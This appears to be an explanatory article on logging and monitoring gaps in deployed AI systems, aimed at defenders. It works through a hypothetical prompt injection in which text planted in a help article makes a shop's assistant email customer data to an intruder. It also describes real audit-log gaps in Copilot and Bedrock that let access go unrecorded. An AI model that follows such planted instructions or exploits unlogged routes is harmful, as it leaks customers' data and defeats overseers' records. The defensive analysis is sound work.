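# Insufficient logging and weak monitoring of deployed AI systems: late detection, hidden weaknesses and unauthorised changes

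## How missing records and weak monitoring put AI systems at risk

Insufficient logging is a security weakness in which a computer system does not record important events, or records them without the details an investigator would need. Weak monitoring means failing to examine records and system behaviour, or examining them too rarely to catch problems in time. An organisation that runs an AI system learns of attacks, faults and tampering mainly through these records and checks. Other computer systems can have the same weaknesses, but AI systems can also go wrong in ways that ordinary records do not capture.

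Insufficient logging and weak monitoring do their harm once a system is in use. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study by the consultancy Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and maintenance. During deployment, an organisation connects a trained model to real users, real data and its other software. Maintenance then keeps the system useful and includes measuring its performance, retraining it on newer data, fixing bugs and installing updates. The boundary between these two phases is loose, and the researchers put monitoring in both.

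### A customer-support assistant and its parts

Suppose an online furniture shop has an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that runs or uses an AI system under its own authority. The provider is the company that developed and supplies the assistant's language model. The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called model weights, that determine how it responds to text.

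Customers deal with more than the model. The shop has written a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's words. Software also adds retrieved data to each question, which consists of passages from help articles and order records, so that the model can answer from current facts. The model can send requests to other programs to look up a parcel, issue a refund or send an email. Each such request is a tool call, and a system that pursues a task over many steps by making tool calls is an AI agent. Tool calls run under accounts, whose passwords and digital keys determine what the assistant may read and change. The hosting is usually a set of servers that the shop rents from a cloud company. An intruder can come in through any of these parts, most of which are ordinary software.

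An event is a change of state worth recording, such as a customer's question, the retrieval of a help article, a refund or an edit to the system prompt. A log is the stored, time-stamped record of events, and an audit log is one that an organisation keeps to show who did what. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring or inspecting a system in use, including by analysing its logs. If nobody opens the files, the shop would have logs but no monitoring. If it monitored without decent logs, a manager who reads ten conversations a week might spot a strange answer but be unable to find out which help article led to it.

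A weakness is a flaw in the software, model, data or configuration that an attacker could exploit, such as a refund tool with no upper limit. Unauthorised manipulation is a change to a system's model, instructions, data, settings or behaviour by someone not permitted to make it. For example, a former contractor might rewrite the system prompt through an account that the shop forgot to close, which is unauthorised manipulation even if the new wording is better. A bad rewrite by the head of support, who is allowed to edit the prompt, is a mistake instead.

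### How the UK study treats logging

The researchers who worked for DSIT named four vulnerabilities of the maintenance phase: delayed security patches, the decay of models as their data go out of date, insider threats, and insufficient logging. They labelled each vulnerability in the study "AI", "software" or "both". "AI" meant the flaw exists only because of machine learning, "software" meant it would exist without machine learning, and "both" meant it arises with either. They labelled insufficient logging "both", but gave a similar design-phase entry, on poor error handling and logging, the "software" label alone. They did not explain the difference. The reason may be that their account of maintenance-phase logging covers performance metrics as well as activities and errors, and an operator needs those metrics to know whether a model still answers well.

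Where such logging falls short, they expected staff to detect problems more slowly and have more trouble resolving them, and malicious people to exploit unnoticed weaknesses to gain access to the system or manipulate it. Attackers might even choose a target because its operators can see so little of what happens in it. This notion of logging is broad and includes monitoring. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the term more narrowly. Its *Insufficient Logging* covers only faults in the product, which either does not record a security-critical event or leaves out important details. The narrower definition is easier to apply, because one can check whether a given event left a record, but it would not cover an operator that keeps complete logs and does not read them.

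The UK study draws on two literature reviews, one of government and industry reports and one of peer-reviewed research, with a cut-off of 10 February 2024 and English-language sources only. The researchers counted 100 publications on the security risks of AI. Seven dealt specifically with distribution and maintenance, compared with 22 on collecting and preparing data and 19 on developing models. Another 22 covered risks comprehensively, so some of those probably discuss distribution and maintenance too. The researchers cited only one work, from 2020, on the consequences of insufficient logging, and they declined to rank the vulnerabilities.

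The interviews added little about AI systems in use. The researchers invited 17 organisations, but only seven took part, and only one of those, a large bank, had deployed its own AI system. None of the clients had an incident plan specific to AI. The study is therefore good evidence that specialists regard missing logs as a weakness of AI systems, but it does not show how often missing logs have led to harm.

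DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of that group had security practices to manage the risks. About a third of all businesses monitored what users did on their systems, which made it one of the least common controls in the survey. These figures do not measure AI logging either.

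### Three failures that feed one another

Poor records and poor monitoring can end in a problem found late, a weakness never found, or a change that nobody authorised.

Problems can go unnoticed even when nobody is attacking the system. The shop's assistant might quote last year's returns period for three weeks before a customer objects. When there is an attacker, late detection gives them more time to act. One case in the UK study concerns ID.me, a company whose automated check compares a selfie with an identity document. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man used wigs and forged driving licences to pass the check, filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and collected at least $3.4 million. DSIT does not say what the company logged, so the case shows the harm that delay can do but not what caused the delay. *A09:2021* (2021), an entry in the security non-profit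 OWASP's list of the main risks to web applications, does connect late detection to missing records. It describes a health plan that lacked logging and monitoring and learned of its own breach from an outsider.

Weaknesses that nobody finds don't appear in statistics. DSIT and the Home Office warn that their survey counts only the breaches that organisations identified and were willing to report, so the true number may well be higher. In the shop, the refund tool without a limit might occasionally pay £900 instead of £90. If the refund isn't recorded alongside the conversation that led to it, the accountants see only slightly higher costs that month. Inadequate logging is itself a hidden weakness. OWASP calls it challenging to test for, since testers often have to interview staff or ask whether anyone noticed a simulated attack.

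After an unauthorised change, a system may keep working normally for almost everyone. In December 2022 an unknown attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public software library with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning toolkit. From 25 to 30 December, computers that installed the toolkit's pre-release version for Linux could fetch the attacker's package instead of the real one, and the package exposed confidential data from those machines.

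Each of these failures can lead to the next. If the shop discovers an intrusion late, the logs from the first days may be gone, and staff may repair the visible damage without learning how the intruder got in. The weakness then remains, and someone can use it to alter the system prompt or a help article. A person who can alter the system can often alter its records too. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an attacker who compromises an agent could erase the evidence if the log does not resist tampering. The next problem is then detected even later. This cycle is an inference from how such systems work. The UK researchers assessed each vulnerability separately and deliberately left out the relations between them.

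### Where the time goes

Detection delay is the time between the start of a compromise or fault and its recognition by someone able to act. It has four parts: the time from the start until the system records some evidence, from that evidence until an alert, from the alert until a person judges it correctly, and from that judgement until someone with the power to intervene receives the case and acts. A hypothetical intrusion into the shop's assistant illustrates all four.

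On 2 March 2026 an intruder signs in to the shop's help-article editor with a contractor's stolen password and adds a paragraph to the article on returns, instructing the model to email the customer's order details to an outside address whenever a refund comes up. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input to make it follow their instructions. The emails start that afternoon. The editor keeps no history of changes, and the assistant's log contains only questions and replies, so for two weeks nothing on record reveals the intrusion. On 16 March, during an unrelated upgrade, an engineer turns on the logging of tool calls, and the next of these emails appears in the log.

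Nobody has written a rule about emails to unfamiliar addresses, so the address goes unnoticed for another nine days, until a monthly report that ranks outside recipients by volume flags it on 25 March. The analyst who reads the alert mistakes the address for a delivery firm's and closes the case. Fourteen days later, on 8 April, a customer complains about a fraudulent caller who knew all about her sofa. A colleague reopens the alert, connects it to the complaint and works out what happened. The colleague doesn't have permission to change the assistant, and the only manager who does is away until 10 April, when she disables the email tool and deletes the paragraph.

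The whole delay is 39 days, and each part of it needs a different remedy. A better alert rule would have saved at most nine days. More analysts would not have helped before 16 March, because there were no records for them to read. The unrecorded fortnight is also the only part that later work cannot fix. The shop can list the customers whose details left after 16 March, but it can only guess about the earlier ones.

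Published figures seldom allow this kind of accounting. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects the intrusion. The median across its investigations was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). It was 122 days for espionage cases and for cases of North Korean IT workers. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the victims of these long intrusions could no longer see how the break-in began. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of the investigations, an outside body raised the alarm in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. These figures cover intrusions of every kind, with no separate figure for AI systems, and leave out any that nobody noticed. They also give only the total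 delay, so a 14-day median could come from missing records, alerts that never fired or alerts that were misjudged.

### What AI adds to the ordinary problem

Much of what happened to the shop could happen to any website. Security teams are familiar with stolen passwords, missing edit histories and misread alerts, and Kutscher judges that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from fundamental human and systemic failures. AI makes several of these problems harder to deal with.

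A model can respond differently to the same input, which Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, give as a reason for monitoring after release. An engineer can usually reproduce a fault in a conventional program by giving it the same input again. If the shop reruns a conversation from 9 March to learn whether the assistant sent an email that day, the assistant may or may not send one in the rerun, and neither result shows what it did originally. Variation also means that the baseline, the measured normal behaviour against which staff compare later behaviour, is a range, and a small manipulation can go unnoticed within it.

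A prompt injection attack may be a paragraph of plain English. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection at its source by having the database keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. A job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate, and a recruiter's system might do it. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this weakness, and he distrusts filters for known phrases because attackers can keep rewording an attack. Searching the logs for those phrases would presumably miss the same attacks. He also advises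 logging tool use as well as the model's inputs and outputs. Attackers will probably need several tries, and a run of failed tool calls could reveal them early.

When a program starts to act differently, software teams first check the history of its code, but an AI system's behaviour can change while its code stays the same. The shop's assistant changed on 2 March although no programmer had touched it. A new version of the provider's model could have had a similar effect, and so could drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour after release. Drift can occur, for instance, when customers begin asking about a product range that did not exist when the provider trained the model. An attacker can imitate drift, and the researchers for DSIT warn that adversaries may deliberately shift a model's input data to steer its predictions. Staff therefore cannot tell from intact code or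 odd behaviour alone whether anyone has tampered with the system.

When an agent acts under a user's account, it can be hard to tell which of them did what. If the shop gives its employees an agent that reads their email and works in the order system under their own logins, a hostile email could induce the agent to export the customer list. The order system's log would show an employee's name, valid permissions and a plausible hour, but nothing to distinguish the agent's act from the employee's. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses one party's privileges for another's benefit, and David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. An investigator would need to know whether a person approved the export, and when, but agent logs may well lack both facts. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which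 researchers replayed existing records of agents' actions through an automated rule-checker and found that the records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Fuller records would still need to be interpreted. In a benchmark of failure logs from groups of cooperating agents, the best of three initial methods identified the step responsible in 14.2% of cases, though newer models may have improved on that.

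## What an AI system needs to record

At 14:05 on 9 March 2026, a week after the intruder edited the returns article, a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant whether she can still return her sofa for a refund. The assistant answers correctly, but it also emails her order details to the intruder's address. The shop logs only questions and replies, so the log has no record of the email. To find out about it, an investigator would need an entry for each step between the question and the reply.

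### One request, step by step

The customer signs in to ask about her order, so the login is the first event to record. The shop should log her account, the time, the sign-in method and whether it worked, plus a session number that connects the login to what she does next. When her question arrives, the shop's software assigns the request a trace number and copies it into every later entry about that request. If forty people are chatting at once, their entries mix in the log, and without trace numbers an investigator can only match them by time.

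A safety filter, a separate program that blocks text breaking the shop's rules, then checks the question. The system should record the filter's version and decision even when the filter lets the text through. If it records only the decisions to block, nobody can later tell whether any other question passed the filter or never reached it.

Next the software retrieves help articles and order records. The log entry needs the search text and the identifier of each document. An identifier alone would mislead an investigator here, because the manager deletes the intruder's paragraph on 10 April and the editor keeps no history. Anyone who opens the returns article after that date finds nothing wrong with it. The shop therefore needs either a version number and an archive of old versions, or a copy of the passage as the model received it. A hash, a short string that a program computes from a text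 and that changes if the text does, would show that the article had changed since March, but the shop could not use it to recover the old wording.

The software now sends the system prompt, the question and the retrieved passages to the model. The shop should record the model it requested and the model that responded, because a provider may use a specific dated version when the request gives only a general model name. It should also record the version of the system prompt, the tools available to the model and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies.

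The model responds with a tool call to send an email. The log entry for this call needs the tool's name, its arguments (here the recipient and the text), the result, and the name of anyone who approved it. It must also separately identify the customer, the agent acting for her, and the account that gave the agent permission to send mail. If the log shows only the mail account, this email looks like any other delivery notice. The result then goes back to the model in a second model call, which produces the answer. A filter checks the answer before the customer sees it.

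A full record of this request might look like the table below. Every entry also has a time, and those from the question onwards have the trace number 7f3a91.

| Step | Event | Fields and their values |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Customer signs in | Account 20418; session 88; password and phone code; success |
| Prompt | Question arrives and input filter runs | Session 88; conversation 512; question text; filter version 3.1; allowed |
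| Retrieval | Search finds two documents | Search text; returns article, version 12, with its text; order 66302 |
| Model call | Model requests a tool | Model requested; model that responded; system prompt version 41; temperature; tools on offer |
| Tool call | Assistant sends an email | Agent "support", version 2.4; acting for account 20418; mail account; recipient; email text; sent; no approval |
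| Answer | Second model call, then output filter runs | Model that responded; answer text; filter version 3.1; allowed |

The table omits the most important event in the case, the intruder's edit of 2 March, because it wasn't part of any conversation. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that organisations record configuration changes and human approvals in the same trail as the model's activity. Every entry would include the time, the type of event, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Their example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt template were live that day and who had approved them, but this information is often scattered across configuration files and email threads.

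The shop's equivalent would be an entry for each edit to a help article, the system prompt, a filter rule or a tool's permissions, with the old and new values and the account that made the edit. Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that their scheme is feasible, but their two cases are invented and they did not try the scheme in a real investigation.

### The same request in a web server's log

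An ordinary web server would record the customer's question in one line:

`2026-03-09 14:05:12 203.0.113.24 POST /assistant/chat 200 1874 6210`

The line gives the date and time, the customer's network address, the type of request and the part of the site that received it. The code 200 means the server handled the request successfully. The last two numbers are the size of the reply in bytes and the time it took in milliseconds. This is a good record of web traffic and would help the shop spot a flood of requests from one address, but it is much less useful for investigating the email.

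| Question | Web-server line | Full AI record |
|---|---|---|
| When did the request arrive, and did the server reply? | Yes | Yes |
| Who asked? | A network address, which several people may share | The customer's account |
| Which model and instructions produced the answer? | No | Yes |
| Which articles did the model receive? | No | Yes, including the hidden paragraph |
| What did the assistant send, and to whom? | No | Yes |
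| Did anyone approve the email? | No | Yes: nobody did |
| Which account added the paragraph? | No | Only with a log of edits to articles |
| Did the paragraph cause the email? | No | Strong evidence but no proof |

The last row shows a general limit of audit trails. Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail establishes the order of events, but establishing causes still takes interpretation. In this case the paragraph matches the email so closely that few people would doubt the connection. With a subtler injection, the shop could rerun the recorded request many times with the paragraph and many times without it, and compare how often the email goes out. The shop would need the full record to do this, because each rerun has to use the same model version, system prompt and settings.

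### Common names for the fields

A company that invents its own field names will have trouble combining its records with those of its cloud or model provider. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for the data programs emit about their own operation. It records each operation, such as a database query, as a timed entry called a span, and a trace ID links the spans of one request. According to the database company Greptime (2026), conventional tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an AI agent.

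OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields that cover most of the shop's request. `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` record which model was requested and which one responded. Other fields record the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the system instructions, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and result of each tool call. Some fields count tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A sudden rise in that count could point to misuse even if nobody had stored the text.

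OpenTelemetry's minimum record for a retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score, so the shop would have to add the document's version itself. The format also has no dedicated field for a person's approval or a safety filter's decision.

Adopting the format does not guarantee that the log will include the text either. Greptime notes that OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's software captures prompts and answers only if someone switches that on. A team could therefore have a dashboard of model names and response times but no copy of the paragraph that misled the model.

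The names are also still changing. For example, the field for the model's provider changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an alert that searches for the old name might stop firing after an update. The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that on 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release.

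OpenTelemetry defines how to write a log entry but leaves the choice of events largely to the operator. MITRE gives some advice on that choice in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In the measure "AI Telemetry Logging", last revised on 30 June 2026, MITRE advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it also advises logging the agent's identity, the intermediate steps of its actions and decisions, its data access, its tool use, and the commands it issues to install software. Installation commands would matter little to the furniture shop but a great deal to a company whose agent writes code, because they can bring in a malicious package.

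A separate ATLAS measure covers an agent's memory, the notes and summaries it keeps between conversations. MITRE recommends recording the source of every update and keeping earlier versions known to be good. If the intruder's instruction had reached the agent's memory, deleting the paragraph from the help article would not have removed the instruction from there.

The logging measure is only a few sentences long and specifies no fields or quantities. MITRE also suggests that logging can deter attackers who want to stay undetected, but cites no evidence. Deterrence seems plausible for an insider who knows what the company records, but less so for a stranger, who usually can't tell whether a chatbot's operator keeps any logs.

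### The draft European standard and its companion

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has drafted a standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), that sets out what AI systems should log. The draft is meant to support the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging.

The draft defines an event broadly, as a change of state or circumstances. Its examples include changes in a system's inputs, accuracy, use of computing resources, security status and data quality. An expected change that fails to occur also counts. If the shop's input filter normally records hundreds of decisions an hour and then records none, the lack of records is an event. To log it, the shop must have written down what it expected, because a program that has stopped running cannot log that it has stopped.

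Under the draft, logs must help identify situations in which a system could present a risk and help reveal a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the rules or its intended purpose. Logs must also help the provider monitor the system after release and let deployers monitor it in operation. Systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, have additional requirements.

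How much a provider must log depends on the harm the system could cause. The draft calls for a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose, meaning that someone can reconstruct from the logs how the system was working. The reconstruction must be good enough to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The provider must examine each hazardous situation it has identified, and a table links the situation's characteristics to specific requirements. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

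The shop's case shows why it matters how long the shop keeps records. Nobody can get the customer's details back from the fraudster, and she complains 30 days after the assistant sends them. A fixed 30-day retention period would barely cover her complaint and would be too short for a customer whom the fraudster calls in May.

However, CEN's draft defines harm more narrowly than a security team would, as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Leaking a customer's data would probably qualify, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, but stealing the shop's confidential supplier prices through the same assistant probably would not. A threat to the AI system itself counts as a hazard only if it is a source of such harm. An organisation that used only this test to decide which events to record could leave out some of the evidence it would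 need to investigate an intrusion.

CEN opened the draft European standard to comment by its national members on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, so the requirements may still change. For the general technique of logging, the draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that was still a final draft on 5 June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

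CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the European edition of the ISO/IEC 24970 draft that went to a vote in November 2025. Under the draft, a log entry can have a timestamp, a source, an event type code, content and a severity level. Entries can result from the system's normal operation, such as a user's request or a software error, from an automated monitor that detects drift or an attack, or from a person's intervention. Organisations must choose which events to log according to risk, and document their criteria and what happens when the log's storage fills up. They have to make connections between entries traceable only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A provider could therefore argue that its product needs no trace numbers, but that argument would be weak for an agent with access to email and refunds.

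The draft also gives the example of logging events more often during a cyberattack. This saves storage, but it only works once someone has noticed the attack. The shop did not recognise the intrusion until 8 April, so extra logging from that day would have missed five weeks of emails. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. This is a reason to start with a generous record and trim it later, because past events cannot be logged afterwards.

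### How much to keep

Full text logs need not take much space. Suppose the shop has 2,000 conversations a day and each full record takes 50 kilobytes. The total is 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. Services with millions of users need more storage, as do agents that run for hours, since every model call may contain the whole history up to that point. CEN warns that logging can also slow a system down. For a small deployer, though, the stronger objection to logging full text is that it puts customers' private information in one more place.

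Keeping only metadata, meaning facts about an interaction without its text, reduces that exposure. The shop could store the time, the account, the model version, the identifiers of the retrieved articles and the name of each tool used. It would then know that the assistant had sent an email after retrieving the returns article. Questions about refunds don't normally require an email, so this might be enough to raise suspicion early. But the shop wouldn't know who received the email or what it contained, so it couldn't tell customers what they had lost.

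Ojewale and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the general audit trail holds hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs with stricter access. Hashes work for text the shop also keeps elsewhere, such as a system prompt or archived versions of an article, but not for a customer's question, which is recorded only in the fuller log. If the shop deletes that log, an investigator can use the hash to confirm a copy of the question that somebody else produces, but can't recover the question from the hash itself.

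The shop could also keep full records of a random sample. Let *s* be the fraction of interactions that it keeps, and suppose an attack takes *n* interactions. The shop discards any one of them with probability 1 − *s*, and all of them with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ if it makes each choice independently. The chance of keeping at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If the shop keeps full records of a 1% sample of its interactions, the chance that it records at least one interaction from an attack of 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The chance would reach 95% only if the shop kept about 5.8% of its interactions or the attacker made 299 attempts. An attack that succeeds at the first attempt has only a 1% chance of leaving a full record, however much damage it does.

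The 40% chance of keeping at least one attempt overstates how useful the log would be, because a single record wouldn't reveal the run of failures that, in David C's view, could expose an attacker. The chance of keeping two or more of the 50 is only about 9%. If 49 attempts fail and the last one works, the chance of keeping the successful one is still 1%. And if the shop samples whole conversations and the attacker makes all 50 attempts in one of them, the shop keeps either all of them or none, so the chance of keeping any falls to 1%.

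Random samples work well for measuring typical behaviour, such as how often the assistant misquotes the returns period. Attacks are rare, so to catch them the shop would do better to choose which records it keeps. It could store metadata for every interaction, and the full text whenever the assistant changes something, sends data outside the company or triggers a filter. A small random sample of the remaining conversations would give staff some chance of finding attacks that the rules did not anticipate. Under these rules the shop would have kept the full record of 9 March, because the assistant sent an email to an outside address. The software would have to hold each full record until the request ended and then decide whether to keep it, because the customer's question alone gave no reason to.

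## How gaps in the record arise

The furniture shop's log lacked tool calls because nobody had switched on logging for them. Other gaps come from vendor software faults, deletion schedules, records split between companies, and AI tools that employees use without telling anyone. Investigators tend to discover gaps too late to fill them, so operators need ways to look for each kind beforehand.

### Five kinds of gap

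*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts logging gaps into five types. The researchers, who work at the travel-technology company Amadeus, built a program that reads an organisation's questionnaire answers and identifies which technical requirements of the EU's AI Act the organisation does not yet meet.

The most basic gap arises when the system never records an event. Jagan S (2026), a customer of Microsoft's AI service for reading documents, wrote on a support forum in February that someone had deleted a trained model for the second time, and asked where to find the logs. A moderator replied that old deletions would not be in the logs and that the customer needed to create a setting to store such records. An operator can test for this gap by performing a known action and checking that it is recorded. For example, the customer could have deleted a test model on the first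 day and then searched the logs for the deletion.

An entry can also lack fields. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a service called Bedrock through which customers use models from several companies. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, when several safety filters assess one request, the log entry lists their findings without identifying which filter made which. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found that Bedrock's entries for some failed calls contained no sign of the error. This fault, which AWS has since fixed, could have made a run of failed attempts look like normal use. A good check is to ask a colleague to work out from a real entry who did what, with which input and what result.

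Some organisations keep records too briefly. Driouich and colleagues' program compares an organisation's stated retention period with the AI Act's six-month minimum, but the stated period may not apply to every record. According to the compliance guide *Control 3.1*, Microsoft's premium audit plan keeps email and file records for a year but records of its Copilot assistant for only 180 days by default. This is slightly short of six calendar months, which have at least 181 days. The safest check is to retrieve the oldest surviving AI record rather than read the setting.

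Gaps also arise when a log depends on staff writing things down or holds only a sample. Comparing the log with an independent count reveals both kinds of gap. For example, if the shop's website counts 60,000 conversations in a month and the log holds 600, only one conversation in a hundred is being recorded.

Finally, a log may not show which version of the system produced an answer. An operator can check this by choosing an answer from three months ago and trying to recover the model version, system prompt and documents used to produce it. The shop could not recover the documents, because its article editor doesn't save earlier versions.

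The scheme is useful for naming gaps but provides little evidence of how common each one is. The researchers tested their program on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, and only two of the five types of logging gap, missing fields and short retention, occurred. The program also relies on what an organisation knows about its own logs, so a company unaware that its vendor had failed to record some events would answer the questionnaire honestly and pass.

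### Missing file accesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Many companies were probably in that position in the summer of 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can read the files an employee has access to. When it summarises a file, the company's audit log should show that Copilot accessed it on the employee's behalf.

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a product that relied on these records and noticed that some were missing. He recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he could reproduce the fault by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot gave him the summary, but the log did not show that it had accessed the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential plans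 without leaving the usual evidence.

Korman had not been looking for a flaw, so he concluded that the same thing must happen to other customers by accident. He could not show an accidental case, because Copilot had removed the old conversation from his chat history. His conclusion is plausible, but there is no public estimate of how many records are missing.

He reported the fault to Microsoft the day he found it. Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing" on 7 July. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, but the report still had the same status. On 2 August the company told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August.

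Korman then asked for a CVE, a public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability. Microsoft refused, saying that customers would receive the fix automatically. heise online's *AI assistant* notes that the company promised in 2024 to issue identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. When Korman objected, Microsoft replied that it had rated this flaw "important", one level below "critical". He accepts that this follows the company's policy but thinks the policy is wrong. He says Microsoft told him on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers.

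Microsoft's fix made later log entries reliable but could not restore the missing ones. Its argument that customers had nothing to do is therefore true of the software but not of their records. A hospital that uses the log to show who opened patients' files would need to know the date of the fix, because the absence of suspicious entries before then proves little.

The fault was also older than Korman first thought. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the AI security company Zenity, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. In April 2024, Office 365 for IT Pros (2024) had pointed out a different fault, in which Copilot's audit records left out its use in the Outlook email program.

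Most public information about Microsoft's reasoning comes from Korman's account of the correspondence. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also states that Microsoft did not notify customers, but it may not be independent evidence. Microsoft does announce some Copilot faults. In early 2026, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, it warned affected users that Copilot had been summarising emails marked confidential. In that case Copilot ignored labels, and the log was not involved.

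### A fix that did not last

A few weeks after the Copilot fix, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found a similar problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents (Knowles, 2026, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*). They created an agent, performed several administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged, and searched the audit log 24 hours later. Four kinds of action had left no record: changing how users sign in to the agent, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to the public and stopped recording its conversations without either change appearing in the audit log.

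Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft fixed it by 5 October. A retest that month found all four records, but in November the records of changes to sign-in and conversation logging were missing again. In January 2026 one of them appeared some of the time, and on 2 March Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Another user, sachinajjaplar (2026), reported in *Copilot Studio Auditing* in February that changing an agent's sign-in settings was recorded as a change of icon, so a search for sign-in changes would not find it.

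These two cases show how to make the known-action check more reliable. Datadog's 24-hour wait matters because a late record looks the same as a missing one until it arrives. The check also needs to be repeated after updates, and run several times on each occasion. If a faulty system still records an action with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all produce a record, and so miss the fault, is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is one half, five tests miss the fault about 3% of the time. If the system loses only one record in ten, it takes 29 tests to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss.

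The log correctly recorded ordinary requests for a summary, so even 29 tests of that kind would have missed the original Copilot fault. Testers need to vary the wording and the route as well as repeat the action. They can also compare the log with a record made by different software, such as the assistant's chat history if it is complete.

### What cloud services record by default

Ordinary settings can leave much larger gaps in the record than software faults do. The table lists the default settings given in documentation available in December 2026. The Azure entries are based partly on pages from June 2025 and April 2026.

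| Service | Recorded by default | Customer must switch on | Text of prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, "runtime" address | Most model calls: caller, time, network address, model | Agent calls, document retrieval, safety-filter decisions | Off, but available as a setting |
| Amazon Bedrock, "mantle" address | Administrative actions, such as starting a training job | Model calls | Not covered by that setting |
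| Azure OpenAI | Measurements, such as the number of requests | Storage of detailed logs | Not in the service's own logs |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | User, time, files accessed, agent and model version, if the company has auditing on | Records of other companies' AI applications | Message identifiers only |

An AWS customer with default settings can therefore see that a model call took place but not what anyone asked. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains how to store the text, but that setting works only for calls to the "runtime" address. For the other address, even the basic record of a call is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, so a team could lose most of its record by switching its software to that address. Entries from the two addresses also have different source names, so existing searches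 and alerts can miss the second set even after someone turns it on.

In *Bedrock Mantle Endpoint Activity Missing from CloudWatch Model Invocation Logs*, a question on AWS's support forum, a customer describes discovering this gap from a bill that showed charges for using the models, though the company's logs were empty. The customer then sent a test message to each address, and only one produced a log entry. An AWS employee replied that this was expected and that the calls should still appear in CloudTrail, AWS's general activity log. According to AWS's documentation, they appear there only after the customer turns on that kind of recording.

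Comparing the bill with the log is a good routine check, but streamed calls can be counted twice. When a Bedrock model streams its answer, AWS records the call and then adds a second event when the answer is complete. An operator who counts both events would expect twice as many calls as took place, or might not notice that half were missing.

Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* states that Azure, the company's cloud, does not store detailed logs until the customer creates a diagnostic setting. Microsoft still described this as a separate step in April 2026. The setting does not add the text of prompts and answers, which Microsoft's *Implement logging and monitoring for Azure OpenAI models* lists among the details missing from the default logging. It also notes that the default logging masks the last part of the caller's network address. Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* states that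 logs in Foundry, Microsoft's newer platform for these models, also lack the text.

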